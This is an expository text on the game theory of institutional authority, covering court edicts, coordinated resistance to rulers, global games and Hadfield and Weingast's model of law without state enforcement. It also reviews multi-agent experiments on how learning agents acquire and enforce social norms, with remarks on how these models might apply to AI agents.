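Suppose there are two types of driver. Prudent drivers have the payoffs above, while reckless drivers gain 3 in convenience and so always speed. One third of drivers are reckless in the good state and two thirds in the bad state. The good state has a probability of 1/4, and drivers know their own type but not the state.

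A prudent driver can learn something from being prudent, since prudent drivers are twice as common in the good state. The probability of the good state, given that one is prudent, is

(¼ × ⅔) / (¼ × ⅔ + ¾ × ⅓) = 2/5.

If every prudent driver complied, the expected share of compliant drivers would be 2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, just under one half. A prudent driver would then gain 1 − 14/15 = 1/15 by speeding. Every prudent driver reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to speed. This holds even in the good state, when two thirds of drivers would have been willing to comply if they had known how many others were prudent.

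A court that can observe the state can solve this problem by announcing the limit only in the good state. Prudent drivers who hear the announcement know that two thirds of drivers are prudent. If the others comply, each of them would now lose 1/3 by speeding, so they comply too. The court has told them how many drivers are prudent and given them a signal to act on. They need the signal as well as the information, because everyone speeding is still an equilibrium in the good state.

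### Why a court may hold back

A court that cares about the prudent drivers may be tempted to announce the limit in the bad state as well. Suppose *A* is 5. If the prudent drivers obeyed, one third of all drivers would comply and each prudent driver would get 6 × ⅓ = 2, compared with 1 if everyone sped. The temptation arises whenever *A* is above 2. But the prudent drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and any who obeyed would regret it, since speeding would have earned 1/3 more. They would also soon find out that the court had misled them, because two thirds of drivers would be ignoring the limit.

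Mailath and colleagues then suppose that the court faces a new set of drivers every period. If more than half the population ever ignores an edict, prudent drivers stop obeying the court for good. With *A* at 5, a misleading edict gains each prudent driver 1 in the current period. Keeping its authority lets the court raise their payoff from 1 to 4 in every later good period, which is worth 3 × ¼ = 0.75 per period on average. If the court values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it should hold back when

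1 ≤ 0.75 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), that is, when *δ* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

For any *A* above 2, the condition is *δ* ≥ (4*A* − 8)/(6*A* − 9). Mailath and colleagues give a threshold of 2/3 for every *A*, but they use 0 as the payoff when everyone speeds, although their own formula gives 1. The corrected threshold is always below 2/3, so their conclusion still holds. A court that cares enough about its future authority will avoid edicts that many people would ignore, even when those edicts would do good now.

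The public in this model is very unforgiving, though. Suppose everyone knew that the court announced the limit in all good periods and in up to two thirds of bad ones. A prudent driver who heard the announcement would still think a good period at least as likely as a bad one, and would lose nothing on average by complying. How much restraint a court needs therefore depends on how people react to its mistakes.

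Mailath and colleagues see this trade-off in the history of the US Supreme Court. They think the government might have ignored a ruling that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans was unconstitutional, and that fear of losing authority heavily influenced the court's positions on school desegregation in the 1950s. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, draw on the legal historian Barry Friedman's finding that the court usually follows public opinion. When it did not, as in the late 1860s and the mid-1930s, the public retaliated.

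These cases fit the model, but judges who simply shared the public's views would often rule the same way. Similarly, a trade registry whose members follow every ruling may have great authority, or it may avoid rulings they would resist.

Limits can also make authority more useful to the person who has it. In another of Myerson's games, one player can invest to improve a prize before the two decide who gets it. If the other player is a leader who can always award the prize to himself, the first player will not invest, and the leader ends up with a poor prize. Myerson concludes that even an absolute monarch may want to limit his own future authority.

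### Resisting a ruler together

People risk little by ignoring a court if others ignore it too, but resisting a ruler who has soldiers is more dangerous. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens, whose interests differ.

The experimental study *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) gives a version with numbers. A ruler can seize wealth from one or both of two citizens. If a seizure succeeds, the victim loses 6, the ruler gains 3, and the other 3 is wasted. The seizure fails only if both citizens challenge it. Suppose a challenge costs a citizen 1 whether or not it works.

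If the ruler seizes wealth from both citizens, each loses 6 by giving in, 7 by challenging alone, and 1 if both challenge. Each should therefore challenge if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will, so coordination should be fairly easy. A cleverer ruler takes wealth only from A and gives 1 of it to B. The table shows how A's and B's payoffs change compared with no seizure.

| | B challenges | B gives in |
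|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | −1, −1 | −7, +1 |
| **A gives in** | −6, 0 | −6, +1 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A can foresee this, so A gives in too, and the ruler succeeds by dividing the citizens.

Weingast's solution depends on repetition. Suppose both citizens challenge every seizure, whoever the victim is, until one of them gives in. After that, neither challenges again, and the ruler seizes wealth from both. By giving in today, B gets 1 instead of losing 1, but then loses 6 in every later period. Challenging is at least as good as giving in when 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which holds when *δ* is at least 1/4. A ruler who expects both citizens to challenge leaves them alone.

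The citizens must also agree on what counts as a seizure. If A considers a new tax a theft and B considers it lawful, B's failure to resist looks like a betrayal to A, and their cooperation may collapse. Mittal and Weingast argue that citizens disagree so much about rights and procedures that they can hardly coordinate without help. A constitution can supply a focal point by stating which acts are violations, and a court's opinions can create new focal points. A ruler may therefore lose power because of a minor but obvious breach, yet survive a more serious one if it is unclear whether it counts as a violation.

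Rulers also depend on officials to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn argue that human rights laws can coordinate these officials if the laws are common knowledge. An official who receives an order to violate someone's rights can then better predict what other officials will do.

Cason and Mui tested the ruler's game with 378 participants in several repeated versions. Even when the same people kept playing together, rulers tried to divide the citizens at least half the time. Repetition helped citizens cooperate, but it also helped rulers punish anyone who took the victim's side. In one version, games lasted eight rounds. In nine of the games where the ruler tried to seize wealth in at least six rounds, only the favored citizen resisted at first, and in eight of those nine the ruler made that citizen the next victim.

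Favored citizens resisted significantly more often when Cason and Mui reshuffled the labels every round, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted. Seizures also fell substantially when the citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The favored citizen's message mattered most, which makes sense because the victim's willingness to resist was seldom in doubt. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) found the same rates of resistance and seizure when groups rather than individuals made each decision.

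### How small changes in belief can end authority

In these models, the same facts can often lead to either obedience or defiance. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this ambiguity can disappear if each player has slightly different information about the situation. Economists call such a model a global game.

Suppose a registry collapses if at least a share *θ* of its members leave. A member that leaves gets 0.6 if the registry collapses and −0.4 if it survives. A member that stays gets 0 either way. If *θ* is between 0 and 1 and every member knows its exact value, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both equilibria.

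Now suppose each member has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* and leaves if the estimate is below some cut-off. A member whose estimate is at the cut-off cannot tell whether most other estimates are higher or lower, so it considers every share of leavers equally likely. It therefore puts the chance of collapse at about 1 − *θ*. Leaving and staying are equally good when 1 − *θ* = 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.6. If the estimates are very accurate, nearly all members leave a registry that would collapse if 59% of them left, and hardly any leave one that would collapse if 61% left.

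The model of revolt in *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024) has the same property. When citizens' costs of revolting are nearly alike, almost all revolt if the average cost is just below a threshold, and almost none do if it is just above. Authority may look secure until shortly before it disappears, and a minor event can end it. The prediction is less firm when citizens share very precise public information, because both outcomes can then be equilibria again.

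Coups follow a similar logic. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters often seize a broadcasting station to make their victory look certain. Fear can also lead citizens to support a coup. Mittal and Weingast cite Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as examples, and argue that a constitution is more stable if it protects what matters most to the people who could overthrow it.

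Myerson's work also suggests why those in power may fight over trifles. For example, two players share a field divided by a fence, and each takes the fruit on one side. If a bush grows through the fence, both may fight over it every day at a loss, because whoever gave it up would be expected to give up everything else.

### What may differ for AI agents

Economists and political scientists built these models to describe people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The most important difference between agents and people may be that many agents run on the same model. Suppose the three delivery agents are copies that read the same data and always make the same forecast, which is right 70% of the time. Their majority is also right only 70% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three equally accurate but independent agents. Because the copies never disagree, majority rule keeps its authority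 among them however often it fails.

Copies could also abandon an institution all at once. The single prediction in a global game depends on small differences between the players' information, and identical copies reading the same notice lack these differences, apart from any randomness in how they respond. An agent that knows it is dealing with copies of itself could treat its own inclination as strong evidence of what the others will do. A prudent driver's own type raises the probability of the good state only from 1/4 to 2/5, but a copy could be much more confident. That confidence would make it easier for the agents to keep obeying together or to revolt together.

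Memory also matters, because a court has no reason to withhold an edict that most people would ignore if they will forget having ignored it. Agents that start each task with no record of the past can't punish an institution for misleading them or carry out Weingast's threat to stop cooperating after one of them gives in. They can do so only if their operators keep records for them.

Even with good memories, agents may not choose their best response. In the letter experiments, groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned an agreed letter without any committed minority, so an arrangement that is stable in theory may not last among language models. Those groups had no leader, however. To study authority directly, a researcher could have agents follow one agent's announcements for many rounds, then make some announcements wrong and record how many wrong ones it takes before the others stop following,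 and whom they follow next. Running the test with copies of one model and then with a mixture of models would show whether copies do switch all at once.

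## How can an institution with no power to punish get its rules enforced?

Suppose the coffee trade's registry can rule that a supplier has broken a contract, but can't fine the supplier or disconnect it. Any penalty then has to come from the supplier's customers, who could stop buying from it for a while. A customer that does so gives up the profit on those purchases, so it is better off, at least for now, ignoring the registry and continuing to buy. Myerson's arbitrator had an easier task, because an agent that ignored the arbitrator's decision hurt itself.

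In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) show that such a registry can still get its rules enforced. Their model has no police or government, and its players care only about their own profits. They call the result a legal order, meaning that an identifiable body deliberately declares some actions wrongful and people largely avoid those actions as a result. A social norm that nobody announced would not qualify. Most economists would also require government enforcement, but Hadfield and Weingast leave it out of the definition so they can ask whether it is necessary.

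### Two buyers, one seller and a public classification

A seller supplies the same two buyers, A and B, in every period. Each buyer pays *P* in advance for goods worth *V*, and the seller spends *c* on each proper delivery. In each period, the seller can skimp on a given buyer's order with probability *w*. Skimping saves the seller *c* and leaves that buyer with goods worth nothing to it. In the example below, *V* is 10, *P* is 6, *w* is 0.3, and everyone values a gain in the next period at *δ* = 0.9 of the same gain now.

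The buyers may disagree about what counts as skimping. Most roasters might not mind if their coffee arrives three days late, but B keeps almost no stock, so the delay stops its production and B considers it a breach. Neither A nor the seller could have predicted this, because B's judgement depends on details of its business that they don't know. Hadfield and Weingast call this private way of judging an idiosyncratic logic. They point out that most earlier models of reputation assume everyone agrees on what cheating is.

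The registry supplies a public classification, *R*, that sorts deliveries into wrongful and not wrongful. A body that does this is a classification institution, a term that Hadfield and Weingast adapted from computer science. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village. In the 2012 version of the model, each period runs as follows:

1. Each buyer decides whether to pay for an order.
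2. The seller learns whether it can cut costs on an order.
3. The seller delivers, and everyone sees what it delivered.
4. A buyer that thinks the seller has wronged it complains publicly.
5. The institution announces whether *R* counts the delivery as wrongful.

Both buyers then decide whether to boycott the seller in the next period. They can't meet to agree on a boycott, so each decides alone.

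### When a boycott deters the seller

Skimping on one order saves the seller *c* immediately. For each buyer that stays away in the next period, the seller loses a profit of *P* − *c*, which it values today at *δ*(*P* − *c*). If *n* buyers boycott for one period, skimping doesn't pay when

*nδ*(*P* − *c*) > *c*, that is, when *c* < *nδP*/(1 + *nδ*).

A single buyer can protect itself by boycotting if proper delivery costs the seller less than 5.4/1.9, or about 2.84. If two buyers boycott, the limit rises to 10.8/2.8, or about 3.86, above which even a joint boycott is too weak. Between these figures, the buyers can protect themselves only by boycotting together. For example, if *c* is 3.5, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 2.25, which is less than the 3.5 it saved by skimping, but a boycott by both costs it 4.5.

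This result depends on boycotts lasting only one period. At a cost of 3.5, the seller would lose about 4.3 if a single buyer stayed away for two periods, so a believable threat to do so would be enough to deter the seller. Hadfield and Weingast assume that only joint boycotts work because they want to study the wrongs that buyers cannot deter alone. The model therefore fits best where each customer is too small to hurt the seller much.

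### Why a buyer would join

Even if the seller skimps whenever it can, a buyer expects to earn (1 − *w*)*V* − *P* = 7 − 6 = 1 per period, so it gives up that amount in each period it boycotts.

A buyer would accept this cost only if it got something in return. Let *r* be the buyer's estimate of how often *R* would condemn an act that the buyer itself considers wrong. If the seller avoids everything that *R* condemns, the buyer's chance of suffering a wrong falls from *w* to (1 − *r*)*w*. Its expected profit per period becomes

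(1 − (1 − *r*)*w*)*V* − *P* = 1 + 3*r*.

So deterrence is worth *rwV*, or 3*r*, to the buyer in every period. A may therefore boycott the seller over B's late coffee even if it doesn't care about B, because a seller that fears the registry's rulings will also treat A better.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in a draft also titled *What is Law?*, worked out how such a practice could start. After a delivery that *R* condemns, A boycotts the seller in period 1 and announces that it is following *R*. In period 2, A boycotts again, and B decides whether to join. If B joins, everyone expects joint boycotts in future, and the seller avoids what *R* condemns from period 3 on. If B keeps buying, the seller continues to skimp.

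B gives up one period's profit and gains *rwV* in every later period. Joining is worthwhile if

*r* ≥ ((1 − *δ*)/*δ*) × ((1 − *w*)*V* − *P*)/(*wV*).

A gives up two periods' profit, and its effort succeeds only with the probability *p* that B joins. Starting the boycott is worthwhile if

*r* ≥ (1/*p*) × ((1 − *δ*²)/*δ*²) × ((1 − *w*)*V* − *P*)/(*wV*).

The table shows the result when *p* is 0.5, with each buyer's costs and gains valued at the start of its own boycott.

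| | A, which starts | B, which joins |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 |
| Later gain if the boycott works | 24.3*r* | 27*r* |
| Chance that it works | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smallest acceptable *r* | about 0.16 | about 0.04 |

A needs *R* to condemn about one in six of the acts it considers wrong, while one in 27 is enough for B. A needs more because it stays away for longer, waits longer for the benefit and may get nothing. If A were certain that B would join, it would need an *r* of only about 0.08, so its doubt about B doubles the *r* it needs.

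Both thresholds are low because wrongs are so common in this market that buying is barely worthwhile, so buyers give up little by boycotting. If *w* were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a buyer would earn 3 per period without any deterrence, and perfect protection would add only 1. B would then need an *r* of at least one third. A would need about 1.4, which is impossible, so A wouldn't start a boycott even if the registry's judgments always matched its own. To start one, A would have to think B at least 70% likely to join. Boycotts therefore become harder to start as wrongs become rarer and trade becomes more worthwhile.

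### What a missed boycott reveals

Suppose the buyers have established a practice of joint boycotts, and the seller then skimps by mistake on one of B's orders. B can't recover its loss, and another boycott would cost each buyer 1. The seller will take the threat of a boycott seriously only if the buyers have a reason to carry it out.

The usual answer in game theory is that players also punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Weingast used this method in a 1990 model of medieval trade. Hadfield and Weingast exclude it because they find it hard to say why anyone would adopt such a strategy, and because buyers who judge wrongs differently have no shared way to tell when a punishment is due. The second reason is less convincing once *R* exists, because the registry could also rule on whether a buyer should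 have joined a boycott. People do sometimes punish those who won't punish, as under caste rules.

Hadfield and Weingast instead rely on what the others infer when a buyer doesn't join a boycott. The others can see what a buyer does but not its *r*, which can change as its business changes or as it learns more about *R*. If A keeps buying after a delivery that is wrongful under *R*, B and the seller conclude that *R* no longer serves A well enough. They expect no more joint boycotts, so B stops boycotting and the seller goes back to skimping. A therefore joins the boycott to keep B and the seller from drawing this conclusion.

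The table shows each buyer's payoffs, with A's first, when *r* is 0.5 for both. Deterrence is then worth 1.5 per period, or 13.5 over all later periods. The payoffs are gains or losses compared with a market in which nobody ever boycotts.

| | B boycotts | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A boycotts** | 12.5, 12.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A buys** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, and A should boycott if it thinks B is at least 7.4% likely to join. But if *r* were only 0.02 for B, B would give up 1 to gain about 0.54 in later periods, so it would keep buying whatever A did. The buyers' expectations about each other can support a boycott only if *R* is useful enough to both of them. Hadfield and Weingast see this as their main departure from earlier accounts of law as a coordinating device, in which people always do better by coordinating.

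The result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is its best one at each point, given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the strategies. In the 2012 version, the players do the following:

- After any delivery that *R* condemns, each buyer boycotts for one period, whichever buyer was the victim. It does so as long as *R* serves it well enough and no one has missed a boycott.
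- The seller avoids deliveries that *R* condemns, unless a buyer has missed a boycott.
- Everyone takes a missed boycott to mean that *R* no longer serves the buyer that missed it.

If the seller makes no mistakes, the buyers never have to boycott, so an observer might see everyone obeying the institution without seeing what enforces it. Deterrence can survive some doubt about the buyers. If the seller thinks each buyer is 10% likely to have lost interest in *R*, the highest cost at which a joint boycott deters it falls from 3.86 to 3.71.

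The 2012 version omits the draft's opening moves. It proves that the equilibrium can exist but doesn't explain how a market would reach it. As the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table suggest, the buyers could also ignore the registry forever, and neither would gain by being the only one to act on it.

The model also assumes that buyers lose confidence in *R* after a single failed boycott. Enforcement would end for good if one buyer missed a boycott because it urgently needed stock or never heard about the ruling. Hadfield and Weingast think that the buyers could wait for several failed boycotts before losing confidence, but they have not proved it. Among AI agents, a missed boycott would be a less reliable sign that the registry fails the buyer's owner, since a language-model agent might keep buying because of a detail in its prompt.

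### Why the rules come to look like law

Legal philosophers have long tried to say which features make a set of rules law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller argued that laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable, possible to obey and directed at future conduct, and that officials must apply them as announced. Philosophers usually defend such features as fair, or because people can't follow rules they have no way of knowing. Hadfield and Weingast argue that many of these features also help keep ordinary people willing to punish those who break the rules.

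The proof covers only some of this argument. It shows that the equilibrium exists if *R* is public and stable, everyone reads it the same way, and it agrees often enough with each buyer's own judgement. It doesn't show that no other kind of institution could work. In their 2014 review, Hadfield and Weingast go further than the 2012 proof supports when they write that the equilibrium can arise "only if" the institution has features such as stability, openness, universality and clarity.

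The requirement that *R* serve both buyers follows from the model. If *R* condemned only wrongs against A, *r* would be zero for B, and B would never join a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement generality in the draft and universality in the published article. They assume only that each buyer wants something in return for boycotting, not that the buyers value fairness.

Buyers also need the rules to be stable for longer than the seller does. To guide the seller, a rule only has to stay fixed from when the seller prepares a delivery until someone judges that delivery. A buyer who boycotts gives up profit now for protection later. If *r* is 0.2, deterrence is worth 0.6 per period, and *R* must last at least two periods after the boycott for the buyer to recover the boycott's cost.

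Clarity and uniqueness matter because buyers learn about each other when one fails to join a boycott. Suppose A thinks *R* condemns a three-day delay and B thinks it doesn't. If B keeps buying, A can't tell whether B has given up on *R* or only reads it differently. A second registry that issued conflicting rulings would cause the same confusion. Hadfield and Weingast infer that someone must have final authority over what *R* means, as a supreme court does, and call this role authoritative stewardship. They expect buyers could tolerate some ambiguity, but not much, and leave the exact amount to future work.

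Hadfield and Weingast's case for general rules starts from the buyers' private judgements. The people who write *R* can't foresee that B will one day run its business with almost no stock, so they can't list every delivery that would harm it. A rule that deliveries more than four days after the agreed date are late can cover buyers they have never met. A collection of past rulings can also cover such buyers if traders can use the reasons given to predict how the next case will be decided. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that an institution that can't predict its users' needs will also attract more support if it treats those users alike.

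Impersonal reasoning means that everyone who applies a rule reaches the same answer. In a market with two buyers, everyone could ask the registry about each delivery. Hadfield and Weingast argue that in a large market these questions would be expensive, would overwhelm whoever had to answer them and would force traders to reveal private information. If traders can apply the rules themselves, they rarely need to ask. This argument is weaker for software agents, which can send thousands of questions at little cost, although they may still have information their owners want kept private.

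The same reasoning suggests that the people who run the registry should have no stake in its rulings. If A offered its own judgement as the trade's standard, the seller couldn't predict that judgement, and B would have reason to expect it to favor A.

Openness means that traders can tell the institution about their own circumstances. B is more likely to trust a registry that lets it explain why a three-day delay stops its production. Hadfield and Weingast connect this to hearings and reasoned argument in court, but the model has no hearings, so the connection is another conjecture.

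### Whom the rules need to protect

In the model, only buyers whose help is needed for enforcement are sure to be protected. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, C, when two boycotters are still enough to deter the seller. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, *R* could count a delivery as wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite. A and B will still boycott the seller if it cheats either of them, but it can keep cheating C.

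C's position changes if A and B sometimes need its help. Suppose only two of the three buyers, chosen at random each period, can buy from the seller. A boycott by A and B alone would then often fail, because C might be one of the two buyers the seller needs. *R* must now offer C enough to win its support.

Even buyers whose help is essential may get very little. In the numerical example, A might get complete protection from *R* while *R* condemned only one in 20 of the wrongs against B. Deterrence would then be worth 3 per period to A and 0.15 to B, but B would still join. A registry could also be stable while ignoring people who never deal with the seller, such as the workers who pick the coffee, because they buy nothing from the exporter and so can't boycott it.

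Hadfield and Weingast point out that the seller could equally be a landlord and the buyers serfs who work the land before they know what share of the harvest the landlord will take. The rules then protect the serfs, because the landlord depends on their labor. The model links any group's protection to its ability to punish.

Hadfield and Weingast therefore ask whether a government that can punish people without its citizens' help would still have a reason to keep its rules general, open and stable. They suspect that such a government could enforce rules no different from a dictator's orders. Some writers on AI have since used this idea in arguments about democracy. But a system that relies on boycotts can also allow any treatment of outsiders, as the peasant example shows.

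### Where *R* comes from, and who does the punishing

Hadfield and Weingast do not model how the buyers settle on a classification. In the example, any stable public standard would work if it condemns at least a sixth of the wrongs against A and at least a twenty-seventh of those against B. A would prefer a standard that mostly protects A, while B would prefer a different one, much like the firms that each preferred their own contract template. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that institutions competing for users would tend to become clearer and more open, but they have not modeled this competition. Computer scientists have built learning agents based on Hadfield and Weingast's model to study how newcomers discover which institution a group already follows.

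With only two buyers, neither can leave the punishing to the other. In a larger market, ten boycotters might deter a seller with a hundred customers, and each customer would prefer that others do it. Hadfield and Weingast expect this problem to be milder than in most models of collective punishment, because a customer that never joins weakens the others' confidence in *R* and so risks its own protection. This seems plausible in a small group, where members notice who is missing, but in a market with thousands of anonymous customers, the seller would learn almost nothing from one more purchase.

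The model also leaves out dishonest complaints. Its buyers receive no compensation after a ruling, so they have no reason to complain about a delivery that satisfied them. A real customer might threaten to report a technical breach unless the seller lowered its price. That threat would be more powerful if the registry's rulings reliably set off boycotts.

If all the buyers judged every delivery the same way, they might not need an institution to tell them what counts as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast note that norms should emerge more easily then. Agents that run on the same language model may come close to such agreement, since they would tend to read a contract the same way. But they act for firms with different needs, and a three-day delay would still hurt B's owner more than A's.

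### Medieval merchants

*Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) uses the model to reinterpret several cases, including long-distance trade in medieval Europe. This trade flourished between roughly the 11th and 14th centuries, when Europe was divided into small political units, and it was arguably beyond the reach of effective government (Masten and Prufer, 2014). Merchants had many possible sources of rules, including guilds, religious authorities and the law merchant, a body of commercial custom. Milgrom, North and Weingast had modeled the law merchant as a way for traders to share information about who had cheated. Hadfield and Weingast add that traders must first agree on what counts as cheating, a more realistic assumption for merchants who dealt in many kinds of goods under different local customs.

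The history suggests that merchants could trade on a large scale without a strong state, but not that they enforced contracts as the model describes. Masten and Prufer note that scholars commonly say the law merchant arose spontaneously. Under Hadfield and Weingast's definition, such customs would form a legal order only if an identifiable body deliberately declared what they required. More direct evidence would be records of merchants who gave up profitable business because a guild or court had ruled that someone else had been cheated. Records of what happened after a prominent merchant ignored such a ruling would be even more useful, because the model predicts that others would then stop enforcing the rules too.

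## Can AI agents learn which rules and institutions a group follows?

The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model already know which registry the others follow. An agent that joins the trade later has to find this out. It may come across a registry that publishes rulings and a hobbyist's bot that publishes a list of bad suppliers, with no label to show which one the other agents act on. To fit in, it needs normative competence, which is the ability to detect sanctions, work out what caused them and adjust its conduct.

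Early experiments on this ability used reinforcement learning, in which a program first acts at random and gradually learns to repeat actions that raise its score. These agents start with no concept of a rule or a punishment. More recent experiments use language models, which can read an announcement and understand a complaint but also have habits from their training.

### Learning to punish before learning to obey

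*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents learn to enforce a rule that someone else has written. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, move around a simple two-dimensional world and eat berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats become worth only 1 point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one poisoned it.

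A taboo on pink berries makes the bad consequence come sooner. An agent that eats one changes color, a mark that the other agents can see but it can't. Any agent can zap a neighbor, who then loses 35 points. The zapper gains 15 points if the target is marked and loses 20 if it isn't, so zappers gain on average only if more than four in seven targets are marked. Zapping a marked agent is third-party punishment, in which someone who wasn't the victim penalizes a rule-breaker.

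The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo on eating it. Groups with the taboo eventually scored higher than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. For part of the training, groups with both taboos scored highest. Their advantage over groups with only the useful taboo was statistically significant in three of ten stretches of training, or in two after correcting for the ten comparisons.

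The order in which the agents learned explains this result. They first stopped zapping unmarked neighbors, then got better at zapping marked ones, and finally began to avoid forbidden berries. Zapping a rule-breaker takes the same skill whatever the rule, but agents must learn to obey each taboo separately. The silly rule led to more violations early on, so the agents got more practice at punishing.

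Differences between populations fit this account. Among 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among 15 with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with both taboos were quicker to zap a marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more than agents from populations with only the useful taboo.

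This benefit probably matters less for language-model agents, which can complain about a supplier or cancel an order without practice. A harmless rule might still help newcomers learn, at little risk, whether the group enforces its rules.

### Learning the rule from other agents' punishments

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves, and every agent could see from the marks who had broken one. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to determine both what the rule was and who had broken it.

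Their agents share a public record of every zap and of every chance to zap that an agent passed up. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would zap another agent in a given scene. An agent that zaps someone receives a bonus if its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove of the target. Otherwise it receives a penalty, which in the main experiments was twice as large as the bonus.

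In one game, 16 agents grow red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single color. Half the agents get twice as much from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green ones. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Each agent takes on the color of the berry it last planted, but tends to turn grey if it has been eating without planting.

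Over 20 runs, the leading color came to cover more than half the field on average, and the groups earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents. They zapped each other no less than the ordinary agents did, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, groups with the classifier also did better over ten runs.

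Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to zap grey neighbors slightly more often than blue ones at the start, the classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus then encourages everyone to zap grey neighbors, which makes planting blue the safe choice. Some groups settled on blue even though no agent preferred it. An agent that learns a group's rule accurately may therefore help keep a poor rule in place.

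Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than ordinary learners but much worse than agents with the full public record. The classifiers had to stop learning after an early phase, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then fell. This may be because once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier sees no more punishments for breaking it and forgets the rule. A newcomer to a well-ordered group has a similar problem, since successful deterrence leaves few punishments to learn from.

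In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer a group's rules from its members' ordinary conduct, without anyone being punished. They quickly learn rules by watching experienced agents, continue to share them as members come and go, and converge on shared rules even when the group starts with none. But the agents comply with whatever rules they infer, so the experiments show how a newcomer could learn a rule but not why it would obey.

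### A rule that the agents can see

None of these groups has an institution that announces its rules. *Altared Environments*, a paper from 2024, adds one to the berry game. An altar in the center of the field displays the color everyone should plant, and an agent that steps onto it stores that color in memory. There are again 16 agents. Eight prefer red berries and eight prefer green, and the altar displays red.

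A zap takes 10 points from both the target and the zapper, but the zapper receives 20 if the target has not been planting red, for a net gain of 10. At the start of training, the agents do not know that these rewards are linked to the altar. The experiment compares this arrangement with a hidden rule, which has the same rewards but no altar, and with free zapping, in which the zapper neither loses nor gains points.

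| | Free zapping | Hidden rule | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapper's net gain if the target is not red | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Zapper's net gain if the target is red | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Can agents see the rule? | There is none | No | Yes |
| Share of the leading color after training | No color took over | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Correct punishment during training | There is no correct target | Agents largely stopped punishing | Increased |

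The groups could thus agree on a color without a visible rule, but the visible rule affected how they maintained that agreement. With the altar, agents kept punishing those that ate without planting, and most agents planted red. Under the hidden rule, several agents still planted nothing or another color. The groups with the altar also earned the most throughout training, by a measure that counts berries eaten and penalties received but excludes what agents gained or lost by zapping others.

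It is less clear that the agents used the altar as a source of rules. The altar displayed red throughout these experiments, so the agents could have learned the right color from the rewards for zapping alone. The evidence would have been much stronger if the altar had switched to green after training and the agents had followed it.

### A second game about what to punish

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of what such an institution does. It begins with a cooperation dilemma, in which an agent can gain by departing from the combination of actions that maximizes the group's total payoff. In the booking game, for example, an agent whose partner waits earns 4 by flooding and 3 by waiting.

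Sarkar and colleagues then add a separate sanction game with the same players. In this game an agent doesn't choose whether to wait or flood. It chooses a classification, meaning a rule that sorts actions into those it will punish and those it won't. If *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff in the original game and *v*ᵢ is the cost it bears in the sanction game, its payoff overall is

*u*ᵢ′ = *u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ.

Sanctions resolve the dilemma if they turn an agent's gain from departing into a loss. In the booking game, the penalty for flooding must be more than 1, so that the payoff of 4 falls below 3.

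The agents could just as well punish waiting. With a penalty of 2, an agent that waited would earn 1 instead of 3, and the group would be stuck with flooding. When the agents meet repeatedly, the sanction game has many equilibria, and a classification institution can select one by declaring which actions to punish.

Let *C*ᵢ\* be the classification that the institution's declaration gives to agent *i*, and let *C*₋ᵢ\* be the classifications it gives to everyone else. The declarations form a correlated equilibrium of the sanction game if, for every agent and every alternative classification *C*ᵢ′,

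E[*v*ᵢ(*C*ᵢ\*, *C*₋ᵢ\*)] < E[*v*ᵢ(*C*ᵢ′, *C*₋ᵢ\*)],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, each agent expects to bear a lower cost by punishing what the institution condemns than by using any other standard, provided that the others follow the institution. Sarkar and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which is correct only if *v* there stands for a payoff and not for a cost.

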